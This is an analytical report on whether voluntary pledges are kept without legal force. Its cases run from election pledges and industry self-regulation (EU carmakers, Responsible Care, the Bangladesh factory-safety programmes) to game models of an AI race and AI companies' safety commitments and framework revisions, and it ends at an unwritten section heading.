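No court enforces a party's election pledges, but *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) disputes the common view that parties break their promises. It draws on more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. In a 2016 manuscript covering 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties had at least partly kept 59 per cent of their pledges. The figure was 86 per cent in Britain, where a single party with a majority governed throughout the sample.

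By comparison, the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, has found that EU countries met the union's numerical fiscal rules only slightly more than half the time. This does not show that election pledges are as credible as law, because a fiscal rule forbids something that governments want to do. A party usually promises things it already wants, so in the promise game it gains nothing by breaking its word.

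The 59 per cent also includes some easy pledges. Governing parties kept 89 per cent of their 755 pledges to leave a policy as it was, and without these the rate falls to 56 per cent. Some pledges are fulfilled whatever the party does. In Germany, 45 per cent of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled. The gap between governing and opposition parties is therefore more informative than the overall rate, though it too reflects who had the power to act.

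Much of the variation in how many pledges parties kept depended on their ability to act. Parties that governed alone, even without a majority in parliament, kept more pledges than parties in coalitions. Within coalitions, the party that led the government kept more than its partners. Making the pledges legally binding would have helped little, because a court cannot give a junior coalition partner the votes it lacks.

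Voters give parties little credit for keeping their pledges. Thomson and colleagues cite a survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. On Guzman's account, a party has little reputation to lose if voters already expect it to break its word. Parties may keep pledges mainly because their own members and factions want the policies.

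### When a possible law makes companies keep a pledge

A pledge can depend on law even if it isn't legally binding, because a company may make it to avoid regulation. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) sets out the standard model. A regulator and a polluter bargain over a voluntary cut in pollution, and both know that the legislature may impose one if they fail to agree.

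Suppose a law would force an industry to cut 100 units of pollution at a cost of 1 per unit, but firms free to choose their own methods could make the same cut for 0.8 per unit. If the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, the industry expects to pay 40, so it would volunteer to cut up to 50 units. A regulator who waits for the law can expect a cut of 40 units, so any pledge between 40 and 50 suits both sides. If the law has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the range rises to between 80 and 100. This matches the result in Segerson and Miceli's working paper (1997) that a more likely law generally raises the voluntary cut, and a sufficiently likely one makes the ideal cut possible but doesn't guarantee it.

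This explains why firms make the pledge, but they also need a reason to keep it. In the promise game, a law passed in response to a breach works like a penalty. Suppose a company would gain 2 by breaking its pledge, others would notice with probability 0.8, and the company would lose 6 if the law passed. If a known breach raises the chance of the law from 10 to 60 per cent, the expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4. This is more than the gain of 2, so the company keeps its pledge. But if the law is 60 per cent likely whatever the company does, a breach adds nothing to its expected loss. The same is true if the legislature is too divided to pass anything. The threat of a law therefore supports a pledge only while legislators could still pass the law and a breach would make them more likely to do so.

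Lobbying can weaken the threat of legislation. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models non-binding agreements when the threatened law is open to political influence. In his model, the agreement is never ideal, but it can be better than the law the legislature would pass.

When a pledge covers many firms, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that some firms may still take part if the industry will be taxed for missing a joint target. Suppose ten firms must cut 50 units between them, each unit costs 1, and the tax would cost each firm 8. Seven firms can make all the cuts for about 7.1 each, which is less than the tax. If one of them left, the remaining six would have to pay 8.3 each and would give up, so all seven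 have reason to stay. The other three pay nothing, so an industry can keep its pledge while several of its members ignore it.

Companies can also use a pledge to persuade campaigners not to demand a law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers have to spend money and effort to influence policy, and firms restrain themselves just enough to make this not worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 4. Voluntary restraint worth 6 to them is then enough to prevent the campaign. It leaves them as well off as the law would have after the cost of campaigning, and the firms avoid a stricter standard. If a campaign would cost 8, restraint worth only 2 is enough. Firms facing poorly organised opponents can therefore avoid a law by doing very little.

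The firms in this model invest in cleaner production before the campaign begins. If they can't undo the investment, the restraint will last after the campaign ends. Firms that only promise to change their conduct later could drop the promise at that point.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of regulation matters more than the pledges themselves. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals where more people belonged to conservation groups, and they took higher membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* describes research in which the threat of regulation significantly reduced emissions, while voluntary commitments had little effect.

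### European carmakers before and after the law

In March 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives the starting point as 186 grams in 1995, so the promised cut was about a quarter. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to meet the same target by 2009.

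The European firms reached their intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams well before its 2003 deadline. But they missed the final target by 10 grams or more, according to Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008*. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, says in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the failure was already clear by 2006 and prompted the EU's binding targets.

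| | Pledge of 1998 | Regulation 443/2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 140 g/km by 2008 | 130 g/km, covering 65% of each maker's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015 |
| Who had to meet it | ACEA's members as a group | Each manufacturer, alone or in a pool |
| Penalty | None | Up to €95 per car for each gram over the limit |
| Official average for all new cars | About 154 g/km in 2008 | Below 130 g/km by 2013, about 120 in 2015 |

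According to official figures, emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. This supports the ranking less strongly than it appears to, because the figures came from a laboratory test that carmakers had learned to exploit. They could test cars with hard tyres, a fully charged battery and tape over the gaps in the bodywork, and some of these tricks were within the rules.

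The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared test results with the fuel that drivers actually used. Cars on the road emitted about 9 per cent more than in the test in 2001 and about 42 per cent more in 2015, with most of the increase in the gap coming after 2008. The official average was about 170 grams in 2001 and fell by 30 per cent by 2015. On these figures, real emissions would have fallen from about 185 grams to 170, a cut of 8 per cent.

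A fine for missing a target gives a firm a reason to improve its measured result by any means. Regulators were almost certain to detect a failed emissions test, but they were much less likely to detect high emissions on the road. Several countries also taxed cars according to the same test results, so carmakers had reasons besides the regulation to exploit the test. The EU began introducing a more realistic test in 2017.

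The binding limit changed what carmakers sold once it became strict. When a limit of 95 grams took effect in 2020, official emissions fell by about 12 per cent in a single year and the share of electric cars roughly tripled. More generous subsidies also contributed. In 2025, when carmakers faced large fines under a stricter limit, the EU let them average their emissions over three years, which reduced the fines they could expect.

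Several things besides legal force changed between the pledge and the regulation. The pledge covered the carmakers jointly, so no single firm was responsible for the failure, whereas the regulation gave each firm a target. Monitoring had also been poor, and Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* criticised the official reports for being regularly late. The timing is hard to interpret too, because carmakers launched ranges of low-emission models in 2008, before the regulation became law. Transport & Environment attributed this to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes. The Japanese and Korean pledges were never properly tested. The European Commission (2009) stopped assessing progress towards them in the year they fell due, because the regulation had replaced them.

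### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. The programme consisted of a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

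In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, as were large, well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. If joining demands little and nobody checks compliance, a pledge may therefore attract the firms that most need to improve their image rather than those that perform best.

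Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other firms. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, but that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it didn't speed up improvement. In later estimates that allow for how firms select themselves into the programme, the toxicity-weighted pollution of members' plants was 15.9 per cent higher than that of comparable plants.

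The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different method, which matches similar plants, gives a much smaller estimate of 0.66. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, so the company needs little outside pressure to prevent it, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

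In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory. If the main weakness had been that breaches went undetected, this should have improved members' conduct. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

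One possible reason is that better detection achieves little when penalties are close to zero. The codes also required procedures rather than specific emissions levels, so a company could pass an audit without polluting less. Federal law had also required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so outsiders could already see the results that mattered most.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on independent checks. His research with Lenox compares firms that made a pledge with firms that didn't, all subject to the same laws. It is good evidence that the pledge did little to reduce pollution while it lacked penalties, but it can't show how much a binding version would have achieved.

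### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Foreign clothing companies set up two programmes to inspect their suppliers' factories. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a legally binding agreement between brands and trade unions. Several large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign it, objecting to its binding terms and open-ended costs. They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no power to take members to arbitration.

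The two programmes covered the same industry in the same country over the same five years, so this is one of the closest comparisons available.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | 26 at an early stage, mostly North American |
| Factories | 1,621 in 2018 | About 770 at an early stage |
| Repairs | 97,235 of 131,953 faults corrected, or 74% | 93% by its own final count in 2018 |
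| Role of unions | Equal share in governing the programme | No equal share in control |
| Disputes with brands | Binding arbitration, enforceable in a brand's home courts | No arbitration with unions |

The Accord's figures come from *Binding Power* (Anner 2018). They don't show that the non-binding programme did better, because the Alliance counted its own repairs by its own method, and a percentage depends on how many faults inspectors look for and whether they keep adding new ones. About half the Accord's factories had fixed at least 90 per cent of the faults its inspectors found at the outset. The safest conclusion is that factories in both programmes carried out most of the repairs demanded of them.

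The two programmes put similar pressure on factories. According to an LSE article, each had independent inspections and firmly enforced its repair plans. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose all the buyers in a programme at once, and the Alliance cut off more than 170 factories. This is the kind of outcasting Hathaway and Shapiro describe, and it did not require the brands to make a legal commitment to the unions. Many factories supplied companies in both programmes, so an Accord inspection could lead to repairs that the Alliance also counted.

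Legal form should matter more for the brands' own promises, such as helping suppliers pay for repairs. In 2016 two global union federations brought arbitration cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and failing to help with the cost. The tribunal, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, decided in 2017 that it could hear the cases. Both brands then settled, one of them for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers. Alliance members faced no such claims from unions. The small number of cases, two among more than 200 companies, could mean that the threat of arbitration worked or that unions found it too slow and expensive to use often.

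Anner attributes the Accord's success to its legal force, the unions' share in running it, the brands' responsibility for their effect on suppliers, and the brands' duty to drop unsafe factories. Comparing the Accord with the Alliance can't separate the effects of these features. The unions were the ones who could bring a case, so legal force might have achieved little without them. The Alliance also wasn't a pure pledge, since its members had contractual duties to the programme.

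The companies also chose which programme to join, so those that accepted arbitration may already have been more willing to pay for repairs, or may have faced more pressure from unions and customers in Europe. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the two programmes covered 3.2 million workers, only about 63 per cent of those making clothes for export.

The binding agreement, the Accord, outlasted the Alliance, which closed at the end of 2018 as planned. The brands and unions in the Accord signed further binding agreements and later extended the programme to Pakistan. But their contract couldn't bind the government of Bangladesh. A court there had ordered the Accord's office to close, and in 2020 a national body run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections.

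## What do game models predict for pledges and rules in an AI race?

Carmakers and clothing brands could expect to stay in business long after breaking a promise, but AI developers may see their situation differently. If the first company or state to build a much more capable system gains a lead that nobody can close, every competitor has a strong reason to spend less time on safety, and punishment for breaking a promise may come too late to matter. Several game models are relevant to promises and rules in such a race, but most of their inputs are assumptions, so they show what a result depends on better than they forecast what developers will do.

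### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions at a small cost and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. But a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

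The table assumes that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and that a developer that wins alone at the safe speed gets a prize averaging 100 per round. An unsafe developer that wins alone averages 150 if it avoids disaster, because it finishes in fewer rounds. The figures leave out the cost of precautions and the developers' small income during the race.

| Risk of disaster | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Safe developer against an unsafe one |
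|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the developers do best if both are unsafe, because finishing faster outweighs the risk. At 60 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 90 per cent, neither developer gains by being unsafe if its rival is safe.

Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the risk is below 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of a developer that skips precautions. That threshold is 33 per cent here. The model also assumes that developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Safety spreads without any rule if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Promises and rules are needed when the risk is between these two thresholds. If skipping precautions gives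 a speed of only 1.1, the thresholds are 9 and 70 per cent.

These thresholds reflect only the developers' gains and losses. If each disaster also did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, skipping precautions would be better overall only at risks below about 3 per cent, instead of 33. The model's case against over-regulation therefore applies to products whose failure mainly hurts the company that made them, and much less to systems that could do widespread harm.

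### An optional commitment with a penalty

Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree to it. Anyone may refuse and skip precautions without a penalty, but a developer that commits and then cheats has its speed cut, either by its rival or by an outside institution. The model includes five strategies:

- Commit, keep the promise and punish a rival that cheats.
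- Commit and keep the promise, but leave the punishing to others.
- Commit and cheat.
- Refuse to commit and skip precautions.
- Refuse to commit but take precautions anyway.

Developers following either of the first two strategies skip precautions if their rival won't commit. If an institution does the punishing, the first strategy drops out.

The table compares these optional commitments with a blanket rule that penalises every unsafe developer, again with a speed of 1.5.

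| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers | Optional commitments | Blanket penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Most refuse and race freely | Effective penalties make many developers safe, and slower than is best for them |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Most are safe | Many stay unsafe if punishing a rival slows the punisher too much |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Most are safe | Most are safe |

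At a risk of 60 per cent, two developers that commit and keep their word get 50 each, while one that refuses gets only 30 because its rival skips precautions too. At a risk of 20 per cent, refusing gives each of them 60 instead of 50, and nobody punishes them for it. Since developers can commit when the risk is high and refuse when it is low, the regulator doesn't need to know how high it is.

Punishment has to slow the cheat more than it slows the punisher. A penalty of 1 cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the rival by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the rival still wins. If it slows the rival by 1, the rival stops and the cheat stays ahead. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survived in that case. An institution outside the race avoids this problem, and its penalties gave similar results. Halving the institution's penalty to 0.5 reduced over-regulation under the blanket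 rule, but also made safety less common in the middle range of risk.

Unlike a developer that makes an ordinary pledge, one that joins these voluntary commitments also accepts a penalty for cheating. Without the penalty, a developer that cheated against a safe rival at a risk of 60 per cent would get 60 instead of 50, so the commitment would fail. Han and colleagues conclude that a voluntary approach works only with enforcement. Their model compares an optional enforced rule with a compulsory one, and does not show that unenforced pledges can replace law. They suggest that developers could use contracts, but expect that an international body would have to apply the penalties.

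A loss of reputation could serve as the penalty if it slowed the cheating developer during the race, for example because staff or investors left, but a fine that a court imposes years later could not. Han and colleagues chose the speeds, risks and penalties in their model instead of estimating them from data. The model also assumes that developers copy strategies based on average payoffs that already include the chance of disaster. Real developers can't learn about a rare catastrophe this way, since skipping precautions will look profitable until the catastrophe happens.

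### Can bad publicity take the place of a penalty?

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no fines, contracts or prize for finishing first. Developers decide whether to make a safe product, and users decide whether to adopt it. Users can pay for a reliable news source, which identifies a developer correctly with probability q, or follow a free one that is no better than a coin toss. Developers make no promises, and the model tests only whether losing customers, one form of L, can make them act safely.

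In the main example, a developer spends 0.1 on safety and gains 0.4 from each user who adopts its product. With q at 0.9, a user who follows the reliable source adopts a safe product 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 10 per cent of the time. Safety therefore earns the developer an extra 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from each such user and nothing extra from anyone else. This gain covers the spending on safety if at least about 31 per cent of users follow the reliable source.

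Users have little reason to keep paying for news once most products are safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.1 for the reliable source. With these payoffs, users do better to trust every developer once about 82 per cent of them are safe. Developers then start cutting corners, users go back to the news, and the cycle repeats. This kind of publicity therefore becomes weaker when it succeeds in making products safer, while a statutory inspection can continue after years of good conduct.

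The result also depends on the strategies developers and users start with. Of more than a million starting mixes, 38.6 per cent ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In a version with a limited number of players who occasionally tried new strategies at random, cooperation could recover even from that state. Safety also collapsed if the model deducted more than about 0.25 from developers' payoffs for being safe, or more than about 0.35 from users' payoffs for getting reliable news.

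As with the commitment model, these values are assumptions. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give real cases in which publicity changed a company's conduct. In 2024, for instance, Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one suggested putting glue on pizza. But users could see that mistake and had a reason to avoid it. The model leaves out harm to society, and a customer may keep buying a useful product that endangers other people.

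### When winning ends the game

The threat of losing future cooperation is weaker in a race, because the breach itself may end the game. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how governments punish each other through later dealings, which a state with overwhelming AI capabilities might no longer depend on.

The payoffs used throughout this report show how quickly the threat weakens. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.8 and the rival detects every breach. A player who breaks a promise gains 2 at once, but he loses future cooperation, worth 8, only if he fails to win the race. The table gives the breaking cost needed to deter him if winning leaves him with the same 3 a round as before, and if it gives him 5 a round permanently.

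| Chance that a breach wins the race | Cost needed if the winner gets 3 a round | Cost needed if the winner gets 5 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 75% | 0 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 |

If breaking the promise is certain to win a lasting lead, the penalty needed to deter it is five times what it would be if the players dealt with each other only once, even though they care about the future. In this case, patience increases the temptation to break the promise, because a patient player also puts more weight on the gains from dominance.

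This affects legal and political commitments alike. A winner may not care about its reputation, and may be rich enough to ignore a fine that looked large when legislators set it. The consequences of breaking a commitment have to arrive before the race is over, or take a form that a winner can't avoid. Law has an advantage if it lets someone stop a dangerous project in time, rather than penalising it afterwards. A pledge could have the same effect if the company's suppliers or staff were ready to stop helping as soon as it broke its word.

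Nobody can measure in advance how large the prize is or how long a lead would last. If rivals can catch up within a year, developers are again playing something close to an ordinary repeated game.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer may promise to hold back only as long as its rivals do. The value of this promise depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is better described as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only if it expects the other to defect.

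In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to bring a high risk of war, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates, and a government that thinks it could win safely would rank the outcomes differently.

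In a trust dilemma, a promise needs a much smaller penalty behind it, because nobody gains by breaking it while the other side keeps its word. The race that Han and colleagues model becomes a trust dilemma once the risk of disaster passes 67 per cent. At 75 per cent, a developer does better by being safe if it is at least 60 per cent confident that its rival will be safe too. But a pledge may do little to create that confidence. A state that secretly meant to race would make the same pledge, because its payoff would be 2 instead of 1 if its rival held back. Katzke and Futerman call a public statement a relatively weak way to commit, and rely on verification instead.

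Conditional promises are less likely to hold as the number of rivals grows. If a company holds back only while all five of its rivals do, and each rival independently has a 0.9 probability of doing so, the condition is met only 59 per cent of the time. Naming fewer rivals would make the promise more likely to hold, but would leave the company exposed to the rivals it didn't name.

### How a leading state might promise restraint

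Patell and Guest consider a state that may gain overwhelming power through AI, using the United States as their example. Its adversaries might attack first to prevent this, so the United States could try to reassure them by promising never to use such power to threaten their survival.

In Patell and Guest's model, a government is either aggressive, meaning it would gain from dominating its rival, or restrained, meaning it would not. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 from domination, and either type would lose 3 in a preventive war. If breaking the promise would lose it 4 in reputation, an aggressive government will make the promise, wait until it is powerful enough, and break it for a net gain of 6. The loss from breaking the promise has to be at least 10 to remove that gain, and Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could make it that large.

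Requiring a sacrifice up front doesn't help either. Both types would give up 2 to avoid a war in which they would lose 3. If reassurance required giving up 4, the restrained government would rather face the war, while the aggressive one would still make the sacrifice because it expects to gain 10 later. An up-front sacrifice screened the IMF's members because qualifying was harder for governments that wanted restrictions, whereas here the aggressive government gains the most from appearing trustworthy.

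Patell and Guest see more promise in assets that a state would lose only if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state could also make itself unable to dominate others, for instance by building AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them. But its rivals would have to confirm this and rule out secret systems, and the technology for doing so is immature. A domestic law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike could help by making a breach more visible and politically harder.

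A pledge can be useful even if it is not fully credible. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by being dominated and 3 by starting a war. It attacks if it thinks domination is more than 15 per cent likely. A pledge that lowers its estimate from 20 to 10 per cent prevents the war. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic than a case where everyone knows who will win. Their evidence includes a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But no survey can show whether voters would punish a leader who had just won lasting dominance for their country.

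### When a treaty lets its members leave

States could also agree on a limit before anyone gains such power. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes terms for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. The treaty would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke assumes that members can't shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

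Some of these terms rest on data. Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members may need to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Only 28 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were that short or shorter. Finke also uses an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and assumes that this gap persists.

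A notice period helps with the end-of-race problem because it gives rivals time to react, which lowers the chance that a member can win by leaving. But the departing member can also use those months to prepare, and it faces no legal penalty if it leaves lawfully. The treaty would therefore bind a determined member for only about four months at a time. A longer notice period would bind members for longer, but some states might then refuse to join, or cheat in secret instead of announcing their withdrawal.

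The treaty's five-year term creates a similar problem. Finke notes that developers who expect the treaty to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. This is the last-round problem of repeated games, and making the treaty legally binding does not remove it. Members would need to monitor those preparations or decide on renewal well before the treaty expires.

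## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety pledges?

AI developers have kept many of the safety promises they have made to governments since 2023. They have also missed some deadlines and rewritten some of the promises most likely to slow them down. Outsiders can't check whether they have kept many of the others. Clear breaches are rare, partly because much of the wording is vague and partly because a company can usually change a pledge before acting against it.

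### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers before release, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
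- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- encourage outsiders to report flaws
- label AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI to work on society's greatest challenges.

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already released, so companies could argue that a release was out of scope. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, it said the model wasn't at the frontier.

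*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on these promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for the answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every question and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

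| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI | Between 37% and 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing, which would be a case of screening.

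Scores also varied widely by topic.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and got full marks automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government access to their models |
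| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and the best scored 67% |

A company can score low and still have kept its promise. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and some have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Suppose 80 of 100 companies protect their models well, and half of those publish the details. Sixty companies then publish nothing, but 40 of them are keeping their promise. Most of the zeros for model weights are therefore best read as cases where outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

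A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to advertise anyway. The scores therefore can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior.

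### Deadlines met and missed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework (a policy on which risks trigger which safeguards) before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to specify the level of risk the company would find intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

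Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten of the original sixteen signatories were among them, including xAI, which had published only a draft. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China were among the six that had not published one, so they broke this promise or at least kept it late. xAI said it would finish its framework within three months, but it missed that deadline too and published the final version in August 2025.

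Google published its framework on time, but a dispute arose over what else the Seoul commitments required. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it had honoured them. It told *Time* that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after that release.

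The critics have a strong case that Google acted against the purpose of the commitments, since people were using the model before they could read about its risks. The case that it broke them is weaker, because the signatories had promised to be transparent about how they applied their frameworks but had not promised a report on the day of release. They had also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders did.

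OpenAI came closer to clearly breaking a pledge about computing power. In July 2023 it promised to use, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. It technically still had three years to keep its promise, and it had never explained how it would count the computing power. But one of the team's two leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety, which damaged its standing with staff and made the suspected breach widely known.

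### Changing a pledge instead of breaking it

A safety framework is a company's own document, so the company can rewrite it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm first that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

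Anthropic has revised its framework several times. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model to need its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it went much further and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for a model's dangers. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

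Anthropic's reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if the more careful ones stopped alone. The argument has some force because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back whatever rivals do is hard to believe when the temptation to break it is strong. A promise that depends on what rivals do is easier to believe but requires less. If no developer ever has a significant lead, Anthropic's promise might never require a pause.

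Strictly speaking, the revision did not breach Anthropic's commitment, because the company had always reserved the right to change its policy with its board's approval, and it announced the change. But anyone who had joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulation because of the pause pledge could no longer rely on it.

The option to revise also weakens the rest of a framework. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company keeps its pledge because a breach would gain it 2 but lose it an expected 2.4 in standing. If it could instead announce a revision and give its reasons, everyone would notice, but it would lose only 1 in standing because it had been open, and so would come out ahead by 1. Under most frameworks, revising a pledge does a company less harm than any other way of escaping it, so the pledge holds only if the company would lose more by revising it than it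 would gain.

### Did pledges cause the pauses of 2026?

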